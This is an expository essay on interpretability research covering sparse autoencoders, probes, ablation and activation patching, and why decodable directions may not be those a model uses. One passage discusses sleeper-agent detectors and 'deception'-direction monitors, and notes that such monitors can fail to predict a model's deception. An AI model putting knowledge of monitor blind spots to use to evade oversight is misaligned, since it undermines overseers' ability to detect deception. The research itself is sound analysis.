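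Agreement was higher with smaller dictionaries and longer training, and higher for SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs. Earlier work on GPT-2 that used the penalty found that more than 90% of latents were shared. TopK SAEs were therefore among the less consistent on real activations, although they were the best at recovering Korznikov's artificial features.

Changing the seed replaces most of an SAE's latents, so an SAE does not produce the one true list of a model's features. The model could still use latents that appear with only one seed, because two SAEs might divide the same subspace in different ways and the model might use the whole subspace. Agreement between seeds would not prove that the model uses a latent either, because any strong pattern in the text could lead every SAE to the same latent.

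### Latents that are active too often

SAE latents are supposed to be rarely active, but some respond to more than 10% of all tokens. These "dense" latents are hard to describe, and researchers have suspected that they are by-products of SAE training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) tested this in Gemma 2 2B and found that some of them matter.

They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the last layer's activations and trained a new SAE on the remainder. This SAE had very few dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by the same number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The dense latents therefore reflect structure in the activations themselves, although this test doesn't show that the model uses that structure.

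Sun and colleagues have evidence that the model uses some of these latents. One group, which makes up 40% of the dense latents in the last layer, lies largely in directions that the model's output weights map to nearly zero. These directions can still affect the output, even though they seem unused, because Gemma divides each activation by a quantity proportional to its length before applying the output weights. A larger component in one of these directions therefore shrinks the components in the others.

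Suppose an activation has a part of length 3 that the output weights read and a part of length 4 in a direction they ignore. Its total length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so dividing by the length shrinks the readable part to 3/5 = 0.6. Without the ignored part, the readable part would be 3/3 = 1. The candidate tokens' scores would be about 1.7 times as far apart, and the model would give its top choice a higher probability.

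Sun and colleagues found this effect when they removed the direction of one pair of dense latents. The model's predictions became more confident, and the change was much smaller when they held the rescaling factor fixed. Other latents in the group had little effect. Looking only at the output weights would have led to the wrong conclusion about this pair.

Another group of latents comes in pairs that point in opposite directions and seem to track the current topic. One pair separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Adding either direction to the activations moved the model's continuation towards that direction's topic in the current text. A language model found 53% to 80% of the continuations unclear when it judged them against examples from other texts, compared with 2% to 5% for examples from the same text. A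 fixed label based on the texts that most activate such a latent would be misleading, even though the model appears to use the direction.

The evidence for other groups of dense latents is weaker. Some follow a token's position in a sentence or whether it is a noun, verb or other content word, but Sun and colleagues mostly report correlations for these. They explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparser features.

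## Can activations alone show which features a model uses?

Better training might make sparse autoencoders more consistent across random seeds and less dependent on the choice of text. It wouldn't solve a more basic problem, which is that the activations at a layer don't determine what later layers do with them. Take two small models that store the same pair of numbers:

model A: h = (x, y), output = x

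model B: h = (x, y), output = y

Two models can produce the same activations on the same data even though model A uses feature x and ignores feature y, and model B does the opposite. A method that works only from the activations must return the same list of features for both models, so the list is wrong for at least one of them. This applies to PCA, clustering and SAEs, and also to probes, because their labels come from the data and are the same for both models. More data doesn't help, since the activations would still be identical.

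Chughtai and Bushnaq raised this problem for real networks in their post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, which distinguished features of the activations from features of the model.

### Could training rule out one of the models?

The proof assumes that any later weights can follow any activations, but training might not produce every combination. Model A stores y without using it, whereas the smallest-weight networks that Braun and colleagues analysed would not store it. A researcher who knew that a network was of this kind could infer from its activations that it uses everything in its hidden layer.

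They still couldn't tell which variables it uses. Compare two more networks:

model C: h = (x, y), outputs x and y

model D: h = (x, y), outputs (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2

Model C uses x and y separately, while model D uses their sum and difference. By Braun's formula, both have the smallest weights that can produce their outputs, and their hidden activations are identical. If x and y are usually zero and rarely active together, a sparse autoencoder will favour x and y in both cases because they give the sparser description. That description matches the features C uses but not the ones D uses.

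When a network's weights are not minimal, its activations can vary even more without changing its output. Braun and colleagues repeated their elephant demonstration with a nonlinear network trained to recognise handwritten digits. They changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted digits stayed the same across the whole training set. They built this network deliberately, so it shows that such activations are possible, not that training normally produces them.

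Mathematical guarantees for SAEs don't show which features a model uses either. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that SAEs can recover the true features, meaning the directions that generated the activations, when those features are extremely sparse. In both models C and D, x and y generated the activations, but only C reads them separately.

### A curve cut into segments

Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine activations that lie along a curve in a ten-dimensional space. An SAE with 500 latents could approximate the curve by giving each latent a short segment, so that only a few are active at a time. The model might instead use 100 directions that divide most of the curve more coarsely but a few important stretches more finely.

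For example, suppose the curve tracks a token's position in a text of 1,000 tokens. The SAE might give each latent two neighbouring positions, while the model might use one direction for each of the first 50 positions and 50 more directions for the remaining 950, with 19 positions each. The SAE would then merge early positions that the model treats as different, and use nine or ten latents for each group of later positions that the model represents with one direction.

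In a real case similar to the SAE's part of this example, Chughtai and Bushnaq report that an SAE trained on the input to GPT-2's first layer learns a set of latents for segments of the curve that encodes position. We would have to look at the later layers to know whether the model itself divides the curve and, if so, where.

### Red squares or red and square

Suppose a model represents four kinds of object (red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles) and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE could learn one latent for each kind of object (a composed dictionary), or one for each colour and each shape (a factored dictionary). The composed dictionary needs one active latent per object and the factored one needs two, so training an SAE to keep few latents active favours the composed dictionary.

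The preference changes when several colours and several shapes are present at once. With k of each, the composed dictionary has k² active latents, one for every combination, while the factored dictionary has 2k.

| Active colours and shapes (k of each) | Composed: k² | Factored: 2k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 |

The two dictionaries are equally sparse at k = 2, and the factored one is sparser from k = 3 onwards. A reply under the post works through the last row with nine options for each factor, which gives 81 latents in the dictionary of combinations and 18 in the factored one. An SAE would then learn the factored dictionary, but the model might still use the 81 combinations because they suit its later computation.

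Many SAEs penalise the total size of the active latents instead of their number, which changes the result again. If each colour and shape contributes a direction of length 1, all at right angles, a red square has length √2. One composed latent then gives a penalty of about 1.41, while a "red" latent and a "square" latent together give 2. With k colours and k shapes, the penalties are 1.41k and 2k. The composed dictionary has the lower penalty for every k, as long as it has room for all the combinations.

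Whether the dictionary learns one feature for "red square" or separate features for "red" and "square" depends on how many things are present at once, which penalty the researcher chose and how large the dictionary is. None of these depends on whether later layers read the combined feature or the separate ones.

Dictionary size came up in an earlier online discussion of an imaginary model that draws animals. The model's first thirty layers determine what the user wants and pass on fifty variables, such as furriness, size and tail length. The remaining layers use these variables to draw. An SAE trained on the later layers would probably find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", even though those layers no longer use either category. You could make the model draw a unicorn by setting the fifty variables by hand, even if its training data contained no unicorns.

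Another participant replied that language models are different because they do a huge number of tasks, roughly one at a time. An SAE has to share its latents among all of these tasks, so it may not have enough for a thousand animals and may represent the fifty attributes instead. This is plausible, but it means the SAE finds the right variables only because its dictionary is small, and a larger dictionary could fail to find them.

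In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a dictionary size that gives a complete list of basic features, and concluded that SAEs don't provide such a list. Smaller SAEs were incomplete, because larger ones had latents for information they missed. The researchers then used a second SAE to split latents into parts, such as "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They suggest choosing whichever size suits the task. That is sensible advice for getting a useful dictionary, but it doesn't show whether the model uses "Einstein" as a whole, its parts, or both.

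### Animals and their attributes

Bushnaq has an example in which a model does both. It has 1,000 variables for animals and 50 for attributes such as furriness and size, and all of them share the same 50-dimensional space. Each animal is also a particular combination of attributes, so there are two ways to write the same activation:

h = c₁f₁ + … + c₁₀₀₀f₁₀₀₀ = a₁g₁ + … + a₅₀g₅₀

The f's are animal directions, the g's are attribute directions, and the c's and a's are the values of the variables. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read the furriness direction, perhaps to predict whether an animal might trigger someone's allergies. Circuits that deal with houses or economies also use the size direction.

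If we describe the model with the animal dictionary, the elephant circuits look simple, but a circuit that reads size has small connections to a thousand animals. With the attribute dictionary, the size circuit looks simple, but an elephant circuit needs fifty connections.

Putting all 1,050 directions in one dictionary doesn't solve this. The thousand animal terms already sum to h, and so do the fifty attribute terms, so together they sum to 2h. Halving every value would correct the total, but the elephant circuit would then get half of its input from the elephant latent and half from the fifty attributes, and every circuit would look complicated. No dictionary can have all of the model's variables as its values and still add up to the activation, so even a perfect SAE would misdescribe some of the circuits.

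Some readers objected that this model has no real concept of an elephant. They argued that if "elephant" is only a sum of attributes, then the attributes are the basic units, and the model can't represent an elephant separately from its usual size and colour. Bushnaq replied that the model can add the "tiny" direction to the elephant direction, and circuits that store facts about elephants will still respond. The two directions interfere slightly, because in 50 dimensions their dot product is typically around 1/√50, or 0.14. He also pointed out that a network's neurons are basic units in the same sense, and describing the network in terms of them rarely makes it easy to understand.

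I think Bushnaq's reply is enough for his purposes. In his example, some circuits read the "elephant" direction, and that matters more than whether "elephant" counts as a concept. How often real models work this way is less clear. Bushnaq expects it to be common, because a language model contains many circuits and they don't have to share one set of directions, but he calls this a guess.

As a remedy, he suggests identifying the circuits first and then seeing which directions they read and write. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) similarly describes activations as representing information, and weights as reading it, transforming it and writing new information.

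### Objections to the argument

Several people who commented on the post thought that activations were still a very good place to start, because the model builds them itself, they are relatively simple, and they contain all the information needed for its prediction. Someone replied that the same is true of the raw list of neuron values, which has no reconstruction error. The difficult part is dividing the activations into the right pieces. But the post's defenders agreed that they had not refuted the approach, and said this was why the title didn't simply call it doomed. An SAE can still provide candidate features to test with other methods.

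Others proposed finding features from the activations first and then checking which ones affect the output. This would work for models A and B, because removing y from model A doesn't change its output. The reply was that if you need information about later computation to find the model's features, you have accepted the post's main claim.

Checking afterwards is also limited in practice, because it can only test the directions that the first step found. In the colour example, removing the "red square" latent changes the output for red squares, and the same is true of the other three latents, so all four would pass even though the model reads colour and shape separately. In the x² example, an SAE might not find the one direction that the next layer reads, and later tests would then miss it too.

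The objection I find most persuasive is that a dictionary can be useful to people even if the model doesn't use it. Knowing that a model represents red squares is informative, and we can still work out the effect of "red" from the latents for red squares and red circles. The commenter who raised this said that knowing which concepts a model represents would be a great achievement, even without knowing exactly how it organises them. The reply was again that the same defence applies to neurons, since we could in principle recover everything from those too. That seems too hasty to me, because people can understand "red square" and usually can't understand a list of neuron values.

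The wrong dictionary can mislead us when we predict what the model will do in a new situation. Suppose the SAE's training data contained no red circles. A model that reads colour and shape separately could handle a red circle correctly, but the composed dictionary would have no latent for one. Someone relying on the dictionary might wrongly conclude that the model can't represent red circles.

Another commenter pointed out that weights aren't enough by themselves either. You could know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it is safe, because that depends on what A and B are. We have to look at the data that produces a model's variables to interpret them.

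### Which uses of interpretability need the model's features?

The problem is most serious for reverse engineering, which aims to explain how a model computes its output. The explanation has to use the variables that the model uses, or it will include false connections and miss real ones.

Looking at the weights doesn't automatically fix this. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that SAEs look for short descriptions of activations, while their own method looks for short descriptions of the parameters that matter on each input. They ultimately want a short description of the computation, and they regard the length of the parameter description as only a proxy for that. They don't yet have a general way to measure how simple a computation is.

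The features of the activations may be enough for monitoring, since an alarm like the sleeper-agent detector can work without explaining the mechanism. *Activation Oracles* (2025) takes this approach further by using language models to answer questions about activations in plain words. The paper acknowledges that this tool is simpler but gives up an understanding of the mechanism, that its answers can be unreliable, and that the oracles are poorly calibrated.

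Chughtai and Bushnaq think that even a monitor can mislead if its direction has no clear causal relationship to the model's computation. Whether this matters depends on the monitor's purpose. If two models had identical activations at the monitored layer but only one acted on a "deception" direction, the monitor would raise the same alarms for both. That would be fine for detecting text that involves deception, but not for predicting that a model is about to deceive someone. For prediction, researchers would need to test the monitor against the model's behaviour, and test it again whenever further training might have changed the later layers.

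The problem hardly affects people who use a language model to analyse text. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) treats each SAE latent as a yes-or-no indicator of whether a concept appears in a document, and uses these indicators in statistical tests. A researcher could test whether job advertisements mention teamwork more often than they did ten years ago. The result depends on whether the latent tracks mentions of teamwork, not on whether the model uses that latent's direction.

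The paper also says its catalogue of latents is intended to span the concepts that a language model uses for reasoning. The statistical tests don't support this claim about the model, but they don't depend on it either. Even the latent for "papers" that Heap and colleagues found in a random network would be a valid, though compute-intensive, way to count how many documents contain the word.

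## What happens when a decodable direction is removed?

To find out whether a model uses a decodable direction, researchers can remove it while the model runs and see whether the output changes. For a unit vector u, ablation replaces the activation h with

h′ = h − (u · h)u

Removing a direction u from an activation sets the value along u to zero and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. The earlier network stores x₁ and x₂ and outputs x₁ − x₂, so h = (3, 1) gives an output of 2. Removing (1, 1)/√2, the direction with 95% of the variance, changes h to (1, −1), and the output is still 2. Removing (1, −1)/√2 instead changes h to (2, 2), and the output drops to 0.

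Many properties take up several directions. If the columns of U are r unit vectors at right angles to each other, removing the whole subspace gives

h′ = h − UUᵀh

Removing a large subspace can harm a model whatever the subspace contains, so researchers repeat the experiment with a random subspace of the same dimension. A random r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional activation space contains r/d of an activation's squared length on average. The model probably uses something in the decoded subspace if removing it does much more damage than removing the random one.

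### Where the test comes from

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed why probes alone can't tell us whether a network uses the information they find. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Some networks saw only sentences in the past tense, so knowing the tense couldn't help them. They then trained probes to tell past from present, where guessing would score 50%. For one type of network, the probe scored 82.8% when the network had seen only the past tense and 82.9% when it had seen the same amount of mixed-tense data.

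Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the vectors started out random, the two scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8% but remained almost equal. In an artificial task, the researchers added the letter "c" at random to half of the input strings. A probe could detect the letter well above chance, even though the letter was irrelevant to the task.

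The training task therefore didn't require these properties, but the trained networks might still respond to them. A network trained only on past-tense sentences hasn't been trained to ignore tense, so its answers might change on present-tense sentences.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides, uses the properties that probes can decode from its activations. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until a probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT's output layer still predicted the right word. Before any removal, its predictions were right about 94% of the time, because the word itself was visible in the input.

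| Property | Directions removed (of 768) | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
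| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes decoded phrase boundaries far better than guessing, which would score about 59%, but removing the boundary information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did much more damage than removing random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, although six is a small sample.

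The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because the procedure removed 96% of BERT's dimensions and removing random dimensions did nearly as much damage. To check whether they had removed more than the property itself, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other useful information.

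### Brackets

Ablations are easier to interpret when we know what the task requires. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers to predict sequences of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, the model has to know the type of the most recent unclosed bracket, called the top of the stack. They also looked for the depth (the number of open brackets) and the distance between two brackets in the tree that describes the nesting.

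In the main model, a probe identified the top of the stack with 100% accuracy. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance, so distance was only weakly decodable. In four models trained on harder versions of the task, the depth probe reached an R² of 0.71 to 0.89.

Removing depth from these four models didn't reduce their accuracy on pairs of brackets at least ten positions apart. In the main model, removing two directions for distance had no measurable effect, and removing eight lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Removing two random directions lowered it by 20 points, and removing eight lowered it by 49, so the directions found with the distance probe mattered less than average. Removing 16 distance directions, a quarter of the model's 64 dimensions, lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with 63 for 16 random directions.

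The researchers then masked one attention edge, the connection through which a closing bracket's position reads from the top of the stack. In the four harder models, accuracy fell from at least 99.8% to between 2% and 5%, about what random guessing would give with 20 to 40 types of bracket. Masking a random edge lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the models depend on this connection and not on the decoded directions. But they trained the probes on the residual stream after the last layer, where removing a direction comes too late to affect attention. They also removed the probe's directions from the vectors that determine where the second layer attends. Attention to the top of the stack then fell by 0.78 when they removed eight dimensions and by 0.89 when they removed 32, on a scale where full attention is 1. They report no random control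 for this test, but it suggests that the model uses some of these directions to find the right bracket.

Another reason to doubt the contrast is that removing the direction for the top of the stack from the residual stream also had a much smaller effect than masking the edge, even though no model can do the task without this information. The residual-stream ablation can therefore miss a variable that the model needs, which weakens the negative results for depth and distance.

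### Removing a truth direction and its parts

The truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues studied separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing its whole direction from Gemma's activations changed 18.1% of the model's "True" or "False" answers, so the model uses the direction to some extent. Removing the 16 latents that the probe shares with the model had about two-thirds of that effect, and removing the 16 latents most closely aligned with the probe had about a third.

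Removing the closely aligned latents had a small effect even though it took away more of the activation's length than removing the shared latents did (13.9% on average, compared with 5.7%). Some of the aligned latents probably contributed little to the probe's prediction because they were rarely active. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 latents by their contribution to the probe's output on real examples, removing them changed 17.6% of answers. So a probe can lead researchers to directions that the model uses, but they also need to know how active each direction is.

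### Decodable in one layer, used in another

The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* used activation patching, not ablation, in an image model that counts squares and rectangles. The model computes its answer from the CLS token, an extra position that gathers information from the rest of the image. By the middle layers, a probe could decode the count from this token with over 90% accuracy, but patching in the token from an image with a different count changed the answer only when done in the final layers.

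In the middle layers, the positions covering the objects mattered more. Patching a single square from an image with two objects into the same square in an image with one changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, although the image still contained only one object. The information in these positions was imprecise, since with three or four objects, patching the rectangle moved the answer towards the correct count without reaching it.

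The paper's tentative explanation is that attention keeps writing partial information from the objects to the CLS token, so the rest of the network overwrites an early patch. By the last layers, the network no longer reads the objects' positions.

BERT shows a similar mismatch between how accurately a property can be decoded and how much removing it affects predictions. When the word was visible, probes could decode its part of speech from every layer with over 80% accuracy. Removing part-of-speech information from layer 11 reduced word-prediction accuracy by 41 points more than the random control did, while removing it from some other layers had little effect or even improved accuracy.

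### Information that the output does not express

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* gave models prompts that stated "KEY1 = [apple]" and "KEY2 = [banana]", separated by filler text, and then asked for KEY1. With 256 tokens of filler after each statement, Qwen2.5-3B often gave the wrong word. On those trials, mentioned earlier, a final-layer probe could still pick out the right word with an accuracy of 0.739, while a middle-layer probe reached only 0.083. Guessing among about 50 candidates would give about 0.02. With 512 tokens of filler, the final-layer probe's accuracy fell to 0.390. In a task that asked for the first of several values given to the same key, it scored 0.354 and 0.124.

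The paper calls this information "present but not used", but the model may have used it to raise the right word's score, though not by enough. In another run at the same distance, the right word's score was on average 1.81 below that of the best wrong word, which corresponds to about a sixth of the wrong word's probability. Removing the probe's directions and measuring the right word's score would help to settle this, even if the final answer stayed wrong.

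The model could also answer correctly when the information was closer. With 1,024 tokens of filler, it got none of 400 trials right, but when the researchers repeated the correct value every 128 tokens, it got 399 right.

Early in training, a model can contain information that its output weights can't yet express. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied this in Pythia with prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the next word should be "are" and not "is". The model's preference between the two words is

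h · (w_are − w_is)

where h is the final activation and the w's are the output weights for each word. A probe can choose any direction to separate singular from plural subjects, but the model's choice depends only on this one.

By step 512, about 0.4% of the way through training, a probe on Pythia-6.9B could identify the subject's number almost perfectly, but the model's own choice was still at chance. Replacing its output weights with those from other points in training, except the final ones, didn't help. The gap mostly closed later, as the activations and output weights changed.

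Removing the probe's direction at step 512 could hardly worsen the model's choice between "is" and "are", but the same experiment later in training might have a large effect. A negative result from an early version of a model is therefore weak evidence about the finished one. Even at step 512, the direction might help predict other words.

### How ablation misses features that a model uses

Ablation can miss a feature if the model has more than one copy of it. Suppose a property s is 0 or 1, the activations contain it along two directions u and v, and the model answers "yes" whenever the two values add up to more than 0.5. When s = 1, the sum is 2. Removing only one direction leaves a sum of 1, so the answer is still "yes", while removing both changes it to "no". The repeated probing in *Amnesic Probing* should find both copies if they are in the same activation, but it can't find copies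 at other positions or in other layers.

Sharma and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in one of four small transformers they trained to match verbs to their subjects. In the other three, masking the second layer's connection from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. The redundant model also sent some of the information through the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when they masked both connections.

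Later layers can also restore information that an experiment has removed. Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from each layer of BERT in turn, then trained new probes on the layers that followed. When they removed it from any of the first seven layers, the new probes scored only 6 to 13 points below their usual accuracy for visible words. Later layers could recompute part of speech from information that remained, such as the word's identity. BERT might therefore depend heavily on part of speech and still show little effect when researchers remove it from an early layer.

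Linear methods also leave nonlinear information in place. Suppose the values along some direction are −1 or 1 for one group of words and −3 or 3 for another, with the two signs equally common. Both groups average zero, so a linear probe can't separate them and a linear method doesn't remove the direction. But two ReLU neurons can compute |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is 1 for one group and 3 for the other. A later layer could use this difference.

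A model may still use a property that a probe predicts no better than chance, because the later layers may be able to compute things that the probe can't. Elazar and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that the model can't use such a property. They do acknowledge that their procedure removes only linear information, and they sometimes found that probes on later layers did better than expected after a removal.

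The effect may also appear only on certain inputs. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing part-of-speech information reduced its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. A test set made up mostly of nouns would have shown a much smaller drop. If a feature matters for only one word in 1,000, a random test set of 1,000 words has about a 37% chance of containing no examples of it.

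The effects of removing different latents can also cancel out. As Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the latents that the probe shared with the model, the share of changed answers rose to 31% at 96 latents. When they removed all 126, it dropped to 10%, because the last 30 pushed the answer in the opposite direction. Someone who tested only the full set would have underestimated how much the model used the first 96.

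Finally, counting changed answers may be too coarse a measure. In two of the twelve categories of statements, removing 16 shared latents changed no answers, possibly because the model gave its original answers much higher probability than the alternatives. The removal could still have narrowed that gap. *What do your logits know?* found that information can affect a model's scores without affecting its answer. It tested image models with yes-or-no questions, such as whether there was a blue sphere. Probes could often use the models' highest token scores to recover details that the question hadn't mentioned, such as the sphere's size and material.

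### What a negative result supports

If performance holds up after an ablation, the model didn't need the removed directions at that place for that task. It may still have used them, since another copy or a later layer could have made up for the loss. Ravichander and colleagues similarly argue that if a model can still do a task after a property is suppressed during training, the task doesn't require that property, but a drop in performance doesn't prove the property was important.

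Testing more outputs lets an experiment rule out smaller effects. If removing a direction changes none of n randomly chosen outputs, we can be 95% confident that it would change less than about 3/n of all outputs on the same kind of text, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is about 0.05. For 1,000 outputs, the limit is 0.3%. This limit doesn't apply to other kinds of text, where the model might depend on the direction much more.

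Some checks make it more convincing when removing a direction has no measurable effect. Researchers can run the same ablation on a variable the model is known to need, to confirm that the method would detect an effect. They can train new probes on later layers to see whether the information has returned. They can compare all of the model's predicted probabilities before and after the removal, and repeat the test at several layers and on different kinds of input.

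Removing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did no harm when the words were visible, and it changed the predicted probabilities no more than removing random directions did. When the words were hidden, removing the boundaries reduced accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points more than removing random directions. Removing them from the middle layers had a larger effect. The original result therefore supports the claim that BERT's output layer doesn't need linearly decodable phrase boundaries to predict a word that is already in the input, but not the broader claim that BERT makes no use of phrase boundaries.

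## Can an intervention make an unused direction look used?

Ablation can miss a variable that a model uses. Interventions can also fail the other way, by changing the output exactly as expected even though the model doesn't normally use the direction. The best-known cases involve activation patching along a single direction. To patch along a unit vector u from one input (the source) into another (the base), researchers replace the base activation h with

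h′ = h + (u · h_source − u · h)u

The intervention replaces the value along u with the source's value and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. Even if the model then answers as though some property had the source's value, u may not carry that property.

### A patch that opens a dormant route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a small network in which this conclusion is doubtful. It takes in a number x and returns the same number:

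h = (x, 0, x), output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third coordinate carries x to the output. The first also varies with x but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is 0 for every input, so the researchers call it dormant.

We now patch along u = (1, 1, 0)/√2, with a source of 5 and a base of 1. The values along u are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2)u = (2, 2, 0). The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. For any pair of inputs, the patched output equals the source's number, although the third coordinate hasn't changed.

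Patching the first or second coordinate alone would not change the output. Patching the combined direction does, because the patch takes the difference along the first coordinate and adds half of it to the second. No input could produce the patched activation (3, 2, 1), since the second coordinate is always 0 without the patch.

Ablation is just as misleading. Removing u from (x, 0, x) leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), which makes the output 0 for every input. An experimenter who ran both tests would have two apparent reasons to think u carries x.

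### Names and facts in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers that use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

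The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a predicted way. They trained one direction inside the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer. The values patched in came from sentences with the two names in the opposite order, so a successful patch would make the model prefer the wrong name.

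| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction above 100% means the model, on average, scored the wrong name above the right one. The MLP's output weights map 3,072 dimensions to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions can't affect anything later. Much of the MLP direction lay in those dimensions. Patching only that part of the direction had no effect, but removing it from the direction eliminated most of the patch's effect. Patching the whole MLP layer even made the model slightly more confident in the right name.

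The residual stream direction kept most of its effect. At least one later head reads each direction there, so the researchers defined the unread part using only three of the heads that copy names. They also calculated which direction would most strongly shift those heads' attention between the names. Its cosine similarity to the direction from DAS was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

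In another test, they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, trained a new direction, and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This reduced the preference for the right name even more than the original direction did. The effect therefore seems to depend on where the MLP is, not on anything it has learned.

They also trained directions in the MLPs of GPT-2 XL so that patching along them changed the model's completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the unread part of each direction, and patching the whole MLP activation barely changed the relative probabilities of the two cities.

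This helps explain why ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to an MLP's output weights, works even in layers where the fact doesn't appear to be stored. Makelov and colleagues found that, across a range of middle layers, ROME's edits are nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction, and that this intervention depends heavily on the direction's unread part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stored the original fact.

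They expect the effect to be common. When two components communicate through the residual stream, any MLP between them also receives the signal, so some of the MLP's unread directions will vary with the signal. The MLP can also write to the direction that the later component reads. Combining one of the unread directions with the MLP direction that produces this write gives a direction that appears to carry the signal.

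### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected to the word "illusion". They had helped develop DAS and regard these effects as ordinary facts about how networks spread information across neurons.

Makelov and colleagues argue that removing the part of a direction that the output weights don't read can lead to rejecting a good direction. In the small network, they treat (0, 0, 1) as the direction that carries x. The output weights read only the part (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a source of 5 and a base of 1, patching with this part alone moves the output from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full change from 1 to 5.

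That calculation leaves the part at its original length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before patching. Rescaling removes the problem, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the problem worse. The patched activation becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5. The rescaled test still can't identify the true direction, because the read part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 lies on the same line and also gives 5. With only one output, every direction that has any effect passes. The test is more informative for GPT-2's MLP, whose output has 768 dimensions.

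A deeper problem, which Makelov and colleagues raise themselves, is the choice of axes. Describe the same network using these three directions at right angles:

(1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, −2)/√6, (−1, 1, 1)/√3

The first now carries x to the output, the second varies but has no effect, and the third could affect the output but is always 0. The supposedly false direction has become the true one, and (0, 0, 1) is now a mixture of an unread direction and a dormant one. The network hasn't changed, so we can't determine from its mathematics alone which description is right.

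Makelov and colleagues reply that real models have meaningful parts, such as attention heads and MLPs, and that mixing activations across them would make explanations worse. They accept that the layer 8 MLP might contain two signals about the names that normally cancel out. They think this is unlikely because the same argument would apply to almost every MLP between two communicating components, even one with random weights.

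The two groups also disagree about how to measure success. Wu and colleagues count a 4% switch rate as finding nothing. They point out that if the right name's probability fell from 50.5% to 50.25%, the model's preference would shrink by about half without changing its answer. But GPT-2's preference is usually much stronger. At its average strength, a 46.7% reduction takes the odds from about 27 to 1 down to about 6 to 1. In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, patching any single attention head in layer 8 switched essentially no answers, even though some of those heads help carry the signal. A low switch rate is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing.

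Their criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it only had to reproduce one answer. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where the test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording.

Both groups accept that a patch can have an effect through a route that is inactive in normal runs, but they disagree about how often this happens and whether such a route counts as part of the model's mechanism. Makelov and colleagues have the better case on the narrower question of what the model normally uses, because patching the whole MLP gives no evidence that the MLP helps communicate the order of the names.

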